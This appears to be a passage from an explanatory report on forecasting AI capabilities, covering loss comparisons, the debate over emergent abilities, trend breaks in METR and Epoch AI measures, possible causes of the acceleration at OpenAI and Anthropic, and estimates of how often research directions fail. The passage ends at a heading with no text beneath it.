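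The number of Epoch index points OpenAI gains per unit of loss seems to have fallen during 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early in the year. According to 机器之心, METR also noted in its analysis that the Epoch index had not sped up to match. A lab that applied the old rate to the new, steeper loss curve would have forecast too large a jump.

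### Comparing one loss with another

A lab that compares its figures with a competitor's, or with its own older ones, has to be sure that they measure the same thing.

One obstacle is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that produces longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions. If two models compress a text equally well, but the first model's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 4.4, a loss of 0.90 for the first corresponds to a loss of 0.99 for the second. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though it reflects no difference in the models' abilities.

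OpenAI has itself switched tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k and GPT-4o used a newer one called o200k, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. If it does not, and the newer tokens are longer on OpenAI's code, then GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows. The usual remedy is to divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens:

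bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token).

In the example above, both models come out at 0.32 bits per byte.

The test text matters as well. Pachocki measures loss on OpenAI's own code because his staff rely on that figure most, but he admits that it is a poor proxy for the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The same problem can affect current models. If a lab doubles the share of code in its training data, its loss on code will probably fall even if the model gets no better at law or biology. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

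Microsoft has made the only clean comparison between companies so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text. The model, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer, had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this access a special case and suggested that labs would need shared test data and bits per byte to make such comparisons routinely. We can infer little from this result about how the finished products compare, since o1 and GPT-4o also had equal losses despite their different abilities.

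The unknown floor causes a different sort of trouble. Pachocki expects that as loss nears the lowest value possible for the text, each small gain will bring a larger leap in ability. How large a leap depends on where the floor is:

| Assumed floor | Share of the avoidable loss removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Share removed from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 48% | 44% |
| 0.40 | 29% | 19% |

If the floor is 0.60, the next 0.07 reduction in loss would be nearly as big a step as the one from GPT-4 to the model that began solving open mathematics problems. With a floor of 0.40, it would be considerably smaller. OpenAI does not know which floor is closer to the true one. Even if it did, the table would rest on the unproven assumption that ability depends on the share of avoidable loss removed.

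### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers argued about unpredictable abilities well before labs published these figures. In 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that overall loss fell smoothly and predictably as models grew, but particular abilities could appear abruptly. Their best-known example came from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Models with up to 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

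Wei, Tay and colleagues named the phenomenon the same year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected many examples from several model families. For instance, asking models to write out their reasoning helped only once they had around 100 billion parameters.

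Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy on one step raised to the power of 20:

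| Accuracy on each step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

As accuracy on each step rises gradually from 90% to 99%, success on the 20-step task goes from rare to usual. The model seems unable to do the 100-step task at all until the last row.

The three researchers tested this by rescoring the GPT-3 family's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the sudden jump became a steady climb. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two strict scoring rules. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

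Their explanation of the suddenness is convincing, but it helps a lab less than it might seem to. Customers and attackers care about whole tasks, and a program that is 95% correct may not run, so for them the jump is real. To forecast when it will come, the lab would need to know how many steps the task has and how accurate the next model will be on each. A model has even odds of completing a 20-step task if it is 96.6% accurate on each step, but a 100-step task requires 99.3%, which means cutting its errors to about a fifth. Small forecasting errors also grow over many steps. If the lab forecasts 97% per step and the true figure is between 96% and 98%, the model's success rate on the 100-step task could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

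Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly either. A model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step, and a model that misunderstands the task at the start may get every later step wrong. A lab also can't compute a per-step accuracy for an ability it hasn't thought to test. OpenAI could watch for progress in mathematics because its staff were already posing open problems.

Scoring methods do not explain every jump. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained base models of several sizes and compared them at equal loss. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, including the MMLU exam, they did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers replaced accuracy with smoother measures. This comes closest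 to experimental support for Pachocki's view. But the base models were trained on similar data, without the reasoning training that could break the link between loss and ability, and the researchers found the threshold by training past it.

By late 2026 three-digit addition has long ceased to be a test of anything, and the dispute has moved to much harder work.

### Predicting abilities early

Newer methods use the inputs to predict a model's general ability, then use that ability to predict its score on the test a lab cares about. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto summarized the ordinary benchmark scores of about 100 public models as a few numbers per model, then used these to predict results on harder tests. Several abilities that had looked emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against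 these numbers. Results from weaker models were also enough to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps using tools. GPT-4 was already out, so this prediction was made after the fact.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of this general kind. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate quantity, either a summary of scores across benchmarks or an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. The researchers checked the methods on 38 existing models and chose one that uses release date to predict Elo rating, then Elo rating to predict benchmark score.

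The researchers then predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, and that simple agents without special tuning would solve 54%. The best published result at that point was about 81%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about 6 points too high, which is respectable over about a year, especially as the researchers had worried that it was too low because it ignored the gains from letting models think for longer.

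Both methods need an existing benchmark on which current models score above zero. A lab could use them to forecast how much better its next model will be at fixing bugs, but not to foresee an ability that every earlier model lacked. Pimpale and colleagues could have used compute as an input but chose the release date instead, so their forecast requires no information about the model and assumes only that the field will keep improving at the same pace.

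## Is progress steady enough to extrapolate?

A forecast based on release dates needs only a rate of improvement. The forecaster draws a line through past models' scores, extends it to the date of the next release and reads off the result. This works while the rate stays the same, but four well-known curves have all bent since the start of 2024:

| Curve | Earlier rate | Later rate | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
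| ECI, best public model | up 6 points a year | up 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 3.5 months | around the start of 2024 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | up about 15 points a year | up about 29 points a year | October 2025 |
| Loss, OpenAI's base models | down 0.022 a year | down 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, so a gain of 14 points a year implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

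METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has risen, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The original estimate was a doubling every 7 months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six models as evidence. A later update added more models, and those released since 2024 showed a doubling about every 3.5 months, or growth of about 10 times a year.

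### Epoch AI's tests for an acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices built for the paper, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the WeirdML benchmark. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, which means a constant rate of progress, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

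A flexible curve can always fit old data closely, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error on models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A straight line and a gently accelerating curve give almost the same forecast over six months, but they can differ much more over two years, so the test is little help to a lab planning that far ahead.

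WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

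The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a lab can train on huge numbers of problems. If that is why they sped up, a lab would be wrong to expect the same rate of progress on work that is hard to grade, such as legal advice.

Between breaks, simple extrapolation has worked well. Six models set a new record on the ECI between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini to GPT-5. A straight line through their current scores rises 14 points a year and reaches 162.0 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5. The older trend of 6 points a year, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have given about 142. This check slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, and a forecaster in August 2025 would have had somewhat different numbers for the same six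 models. Still, an error of half a point after ten months is much smaller than the 20-point error from using the trend from before the break.

Time horizon estimates are too noisy for a test like this. Lee lists 3 hours for GPT-5, somewhat above METR's first estimate. Starting from 3 hours, a model released six months later would reach about 10 hours if the horizon doubled every 3.5 months, or about 5.4 hours if it doubled every 7 months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes both forecasts.

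Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's time-horizon tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. If those people were all 30% too slow, every model's time horizon would be too long by the same factor and the slope would not change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope, and METR has the fewest human times for long tasks.

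### METR's measurement of Anthropic

For its assessment of Anthropic, METR used the AECI scores of the company's models, including unreleased ones. It estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the project's staff hold this view, though disagreement remains. Beforehand, they thought a marked speed-up would be surprising because research usually brings diminishing returns.

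The estimate also depends on analytical choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier growth was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

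Epoch AI's public scores show a similar gap. The table compares Anthropic's best public model with the best from any lab at about the start of METR's baseline period, at the end of it, and in June 2026:

| | Anthropic | Any lab |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.5 |
| End of September 2025 | 146.9 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Points a year, first period | 12.9 | 14.8 |
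| Points a year, second period | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| Second rate divided by first | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Anthropic led in early 2024, had fallen 3 points behind OpenAI by September 2025, and led again in June 2026, so part of its speed-up was catching up. The ratio of 1.2 for the whole field may not reflect a real acceleration, because the 90% interval for Fable 5's score extends about 3 points either way, enough to change the second rate by more than 4 points a year.

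The measured gain also depends on the index. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, Epoch AI's index rose 21 points (141.8 to 162.5), while Anthropic's rose 29 (140.5 to 169.9). The public benchmarks may have too few hard questions left to measure the whole gain, or Anthropic's internal benchmarks may suit its own models. METR lists the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, but also notes signs that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

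### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

OpenAI's loss record has the sharpest break. Cotra and Denain at METR plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

The difference decides how soon OpenAI gets from the 0.732 of its November model to the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where it expects new abilities. The time left is the remaining gap divided by the yearly rate:

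| Target loss | Gap from 0.732 | At 0.156 a year | At 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.032 | 2.5 months | 17 months |
| 0.68 | 0.052 | 4 months | 28 months |

OpenAI would reach the top of the range in early 2027 under the new trend and in spring 2028 under the old one. A safety team that needs a year to prepare its tests would have enough time only under the old trend.

The shorter estimates may be too short. Cotra and Denain left the November model out of their fit, and their line describes models at release, usually some time after training. OpenAI also expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown floor.

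OpenAI could learn which trend it is on from a single new series of small training runs of increasing size, months before outsiders see any evidence. After 2.5 months, the old trend would put the loss at about 0.727 and the new one at 0.70. That gap is several times larger than the errors labs make when they forecast a run's loss from small models.

### Why the curves may have bent

How each trend continues depends on what changed its slope. AI help with research could keep growing, but a backlog of ideas or a stock of unused computers can speed up a lab only until it is used up.

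METR guesses that AI help accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI help accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast without it. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The public evidence for the guess is thin. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each produced 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos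 actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold speed-up, meaning everyone did four hours' work in an hour, was very unlikely.

AI can greatly speed up individuals' work while only doubling the pace of overall progress. Suppose a project's time is split equally between staff work and waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

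Outsiders cannot check how much of METR's case rests on such reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the published report as a "redacted non-AI factor". The private information METR saw seems to have pointed to a faster pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report in August to have understated the acceleration.

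By contrast, a footnote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the company's break, a steep fall in loss, mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It gives automation a smaller share of the credit, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a fuller version of this account. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, enough time for a few larger runs of three or four months each if they overlapped. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then put idle computing capacity to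 use.

The size of the fall supports this reading. Under the early scaling law, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Going from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year would therefore take about 45 times as much effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods). A fall of 0.022, the earlier yearly rate, would take only about 1.6 times as much. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from other data and ignores the floor. Still, a lab is unlikely to get a 45-fold gain every year by buying chips and steadily improving its methods, though it could do so once by using ideas and computers it had saved up.

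Reinforcement learning (RL) may have caused a similar one-time gain on the time horizon and the capability index. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that labs were quickly raising their RL compute to the level of pretraining, and that the extra speed would end once the two were equal. The long-run trend would then have moved forward by less than a year. To see why the gain runs out, suppose a lab's total training compute grows fourfold a year and RL's share rises from 1% to 50% in one year. RL compute would grow 200-fold that year, but at most eightfold the next, even if the lab stopped pretraining entirely.

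Much of Anthropic's progress must have come from better methods, whether people or AI found them, because larger training runs alone do not account for it. METR is confident that the company did not start scaling its training compute faster. Kaplan also disclosed in December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less.

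Some of the bend could also come from the measurements. The tokenizer change that Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* dates from 2024, so it cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made earlier progress look too slow. If the new tokens were 5% longer, the loss was really falling by about 0.035 a year before the break instead of 0.022, and the fall then sped up about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

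People write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and labs train models with benchmarks in mind. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects that this tends to produce straight lines on the indexes whether or not the underlying progress is steady.

The backlog seems the best explanation for OpenAI's loss, since the company gives a version of it and the timing fits. A forecaster who accepts it should expect the slope to ease at some point, perhaps to something steeper than 0.022. For Anthropic, nobody outside the company and METR can weigh AI help against the other causes, so a forecaster has to allow for any pace from the old one to about three times that.

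### One release above the trend: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the clearest recent case of a model that seemed to break the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives its estimate of the jump in its title. To express such a jump in hours, forecasters fitted a line through models that had both an index score and a measured time horizon, then used it to find the time horizon that matched Mythos Preview's index score.

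One forecast of this kind gave 87 hours. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* first estimated 40.3 hours for the model, then lowered the estimate to 33.8. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours two months earlier, so 33.8 hours is one and a half doublings and 87 hours is almost three. At the usual 3.5 months per doubling, those are about five and ten months of progress. Small differences in the index can produce this disagreement. For example, the 7-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Fable 5 corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in hours.

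METR then tested an early version of Mythos Preview and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This is compatible with both forecasts and also with no jump, since the 3.5-month trend from Opus 4.6 gives about 18 hours for April.

METR could not be more exact because the model was near the ceiling of its test suite. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. The 33.8-hour forecast came with an estimate of 4.6 hours for the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, and the two figures together fix how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If that steepness holds, three possible time horizons would look like this in a test:

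| True time horizon | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Expected successes in ten 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 72% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 33.8 hours | 82% | 63% | 6.3 |
| 87 hours | 89% | 76% | 7.6 |

A model with a time horizon of 87 hours should solve only about one more of the ten long tasks than a model with a horizon of 33.8 hours, and luck alone moves the count by about 1.5. A single task with a faulty scoring program could decide which model scores higher. To tell such models apart, METR would need many tasks that take a person 50 or 100 hours, and it would have to pay skilled people for one to three weeks of work on each.

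Even a good measurement on such tasks might not predict performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

Only later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a single step up, after which Anthropic's models would keep improving at their old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calls this plausible because leaked information described the model as part of a new tier, larger than Opus. It also gives a guess of around 10^27 operations for the model's training, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. If that is right, the models just before it were below the trend, and the next ones might improve more slowly. Kaplan's figure of less than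 10^26 operations applies to most of the 2026 models, so Mythos Preview could be an exception.

If the slope changed, the models after Mythos Preview should keep pulling away from the old line. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a single step, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out that explanation. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect Anthropic's research raised the figure to 1.69. He also noticed that the Opus models were improving by about 35 points a year and the Mythos models by 27 to 29. At those rates the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so one of the slopes has to change. He suspects that Opus was catching up because Anthropic could train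 it on Mythos's output.

The scores since June suggest both a jump and a steeper slope. Anthropic's index rose 9.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 22 points a year. That is well above the old rate of 15 but below METR's 29, which also counts unreleased models on the dates Anthropic finished them. Starting from Fable 5.2's score of 179.4, the three rates give forecasts of about 194, 201 and 208 for November 2027. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, a model at the highest forecast could complete tasks about seven times as long as one at the lowest.

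## What share of research directions fail?

No lab publishes a count of the research directions it has abandoned, so outsiders have to infer the failure rate. A direction can be anything from a small change in the training recipe to a programme that lasts years. The public evidence covers mostly small changes, and most of it suggests a failure rate of about 70% to 95%. Nobody outside the labs knows the rate for long programmes, such as the pretraining research that OpenAI credits for the recent fall in its loss.

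Estimates differ partly because "failure" can mean three things. An idea may have no effect, it may help small models but not larger ones, or it may help at every size but have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit, such as slower training.

### Re-tests of published ideas

The most direct evidence comes from testing many published improvements under identical conditions. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters with each change, using the same text and settings, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to see how much the score varies by chance.

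The failure rate depends on where one sets the bar:

| What counts as success | Changes that succeed, out of 19 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain over the unmodified model | 12 | 37% |
| A gain larger than the usual random variation | 6 | 68% |
| A gain that survives a correction for running 19 tests | 2 | 89% |
| The same, and training also works at 3 billion parameters | 1 | 95% |

Without the correction, 19 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 62% chance of producing at least one. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely. That suits a lab deciding whether to trust one particular change, but it is too strict for counting how many of the six are real. On average, luck alone should make about 0.5 of the 19 changes look like improvements, which suggests that five or six are real and that about 70% of the changes failed.

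HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal signals, is the clearest case of an idea that stopped working at scale. It ranked second at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion all three training runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Zhao's team attributes the failures to a known instability that grows with the number of layers.

The other results at 3 billion parameters were better than the last row of the table suggests. Seven changes scored 0.9 to 1.7 points above the unmodified model, including two whose gains had been within the noise at the smaller size. If those seven count as successes, the failure rate is at most 63%. But the team trained the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model only once, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are exaggerated. The best change at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth of the seven at 3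 billion, so a lab can use a small test to learn whether an idea helps but can't rely on it to learn which idea helps most.

Zhao's team was updating *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a well-known Google study with results for 51 variants of a model with 223 million parameters. Fifteen variants ended pretraining with a lower loss than the unmodified Transformer, so 71% failed by this measure. Only eight cut the loss by more than 1%, and three of those did it by adding a lot of parameters. Counting only the other five as successes raises the failure rate to 90%. All five are versions of one idea, a gate that controls how much signal passes through part of each layer.

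The three that added parameters show how a judgment about computing resources can become outdated. Two were mixtures of experts, the architecture that Marin has since used for its largest model. One, the Switch Transformer, had the lowest loss of all 51 variants. It needed only about 5% more arithmetic than the baseline but five times as many parameters, so a lab short of memory in 2021 could reasonably have dropped it.

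Narang and colleagues tested whether tuning could fix one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. Two beat the original configuration, but neither matched the ordinary Transformer.

These re-tests make the failure rate look too low because every idea had already worked for its inventors, who thought it worth publishing. A lab's untested ideas should fail more often. The re-tests can also make the rate look too high, because an idea may need its own settings or the testers may build it wrongly. Narang's group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was right. Zhao's team tested two ideas whose inventors report gains in much larger models, and both scored badly in simplified form.

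Several of the ideas that worked in Narang's tests came from the codebase used for those tests. That suggests whether an idea works often depends on details of the surrounding software. A lab that develops and tests ideas in its own code may therefore have a lower failure rate than outsiders who re-test them, though some of its successes would not work elsewhere.

### Controlled experiments at software firms

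Large software companies keep better records of failure. In an A/B test, they show a change to a random group of users and compare the results with those of users who kept the old version. GrowthBook, a company that sells testing software, lists published success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, and 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) points out that companies count successes in different ways and that nobody knows the true rates, so these figures are rough.

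According to Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments*, ideas that did not succeed at Microsoft were about equally likely to have no effect and to do harm. Similarly, of Zhao's 19 changes, six helped, seven made no clear difference and six hurt.

Bing's lower success rate probably reflects how much it had already been improved. *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi*, by Buteau, quotes Ron Kohavi, who ran experiments at Bing, explaining its failure rate of around 85% by calling it "a much more optimized domain". Frontier labs have also spent years improving their pretraining recipes, so a new pretraining idea probably has odds closer to Bing's than to Microsoft's overall. Ideas for a newer method, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024, should have better odds.

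A low success rate also makes the apparent successes less trustworthy. Let π be the share of ideas that do nothing, α the chance that a useless idea passes the test by luck, and 1 − β the chance that a good idea passes. The share of passing ideas that are really useless is then

απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)).

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. With the usual standards, 80 of the good ideas pass, and so do 2.5% of the 900 useless ones, or about 22. So about 22% of the ideas that pass are useless, compared with about 6% at a company where a third of ideas work. Lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the 22% to about 5%, but each test would need about 50% more data to catch the same number of good ideas.

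For a lab, this means some changes in its recipe contribute nothing, so adding up the gains measured in small tests will overstate the combined effect of the changes on the new generation. The comparison with websites is loose, because a web company can try a new button for very little money, whereas some research ideas take a team months to build.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has detailed documentation of its successes but almost none of its failures. To study what kinds of ideas succeed, a METR researcher, with help from an AI model, rated the depth and origin of 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). Together the records made training 31 times as fast.

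Most of the gain came from modest ideas. Shallow and moderate ones, such as changing a setting or adopting a newly released software library, account for about 21 of the 31 times, so the deeper ideas multiplied the speed by only about 1.5. Sorted by origin, the gains multiply as follows:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
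| Invented for the contest | 1.6 times |

Contributors began by applying published research. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The early invention was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for turning errors into parameter changes). Muon appears in the table as a single record, which doesn't show that Chinese labs later used it for the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

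Nobody can compute a failure rate from the contest, because contributors submit only what worked. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran a small search that does allow the calculation. According to Fortune (2026), he had an AI agent spend two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, so about 97% of the experiments failed. The failure rate per idea must be lower, because an agent typically tries several settings of the same idea. Together, the 20 improvements made training 11% faster on a larger, though still small, model, an average of about half a percent each.

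A record of failures would be unreliable in any case, because an idea can fail for reasons unrelated to its merit. In early 2026 an AI system called Station found that the contest's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Anyone who had tried changing that setting would have concluded it made no difference.

### How much computing goes to experiments

A lab's budget is another clue to how many research directions fail. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

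Both numbers are rough. Epoch AI, which made the original estimate, worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the latter being one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI used three, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs 8%. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure would leave most of the money for other work.

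The remaining 90% includes experiments on successful ideas, which usually need more of them, so it is not a failure rate. Suppose a lab tests ten ideas at $1 million each, then spends $20 million more on larger tests of the one that works. Nine of the ten ideas failed, but they accounted for only $9 million of the $30 million. A lab that drops bad ideas early can have a high failure rate and still spend little on failures. If it abandons a few expensive projects late, it can spend a lot on failures even with a low failure rate.

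In principle, spending by companies that follow the leaders could reveal how much of the cost goes into finding out what works. Followers can read papers, hear rumours and study the leaders' models, so they should need fewer experiments and devote more of their budget to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, published their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Only MiniMax's share fits the theory, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Three companies are too few to settle the matter.

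OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. No public estimate splits that sum between experiments and final training runs.

### Thirty bets at 10% each

Suppose a lab pursues 30 directions, each with a 10% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^30 = 96%.

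The lab expects 27 failures, yet it can be fairly confident of at least one success if the ideas succeed or fail independently. But ideas often depend on the same base model, the same data or the same assumption about what limits progress, and if that assumption is wrong they fail together. If a lab cannot get large pretraining runs to work, which gw says was OpenAI's position for two years, thirty good ideas for improving pretraining may all look useless until somebody fixes the underlying problem.

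To see the effect, suppose that half the time every bet has a 2% chance and half the time every bet has an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, and the lab still expects three successes. But the chance of at least one is now 45% in the bad case and 99.7% in the good case, or 73% overall. Adding more bets of the same kind closes the gap slowly:

| Number of bets | Chance of a success if independent | Chance if all share good or bad conditions |
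|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 73% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 93% |

Spreading bets across areas helps more than adding bets in one area. Splitting 30 bets evenly between two unrelated areas, each with its own good or bad conditions, instead of putting them all in one raises the chance of at least one success from 73% to 84%. Reaching 84% in a single area would take nearly 60 bets. A lab can rarely tell whether its bets are independent or share the same conditions, because ten failures in a row have a 35% chance even if the bets are independent.

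### Why most ideas can fail while progress stays steady

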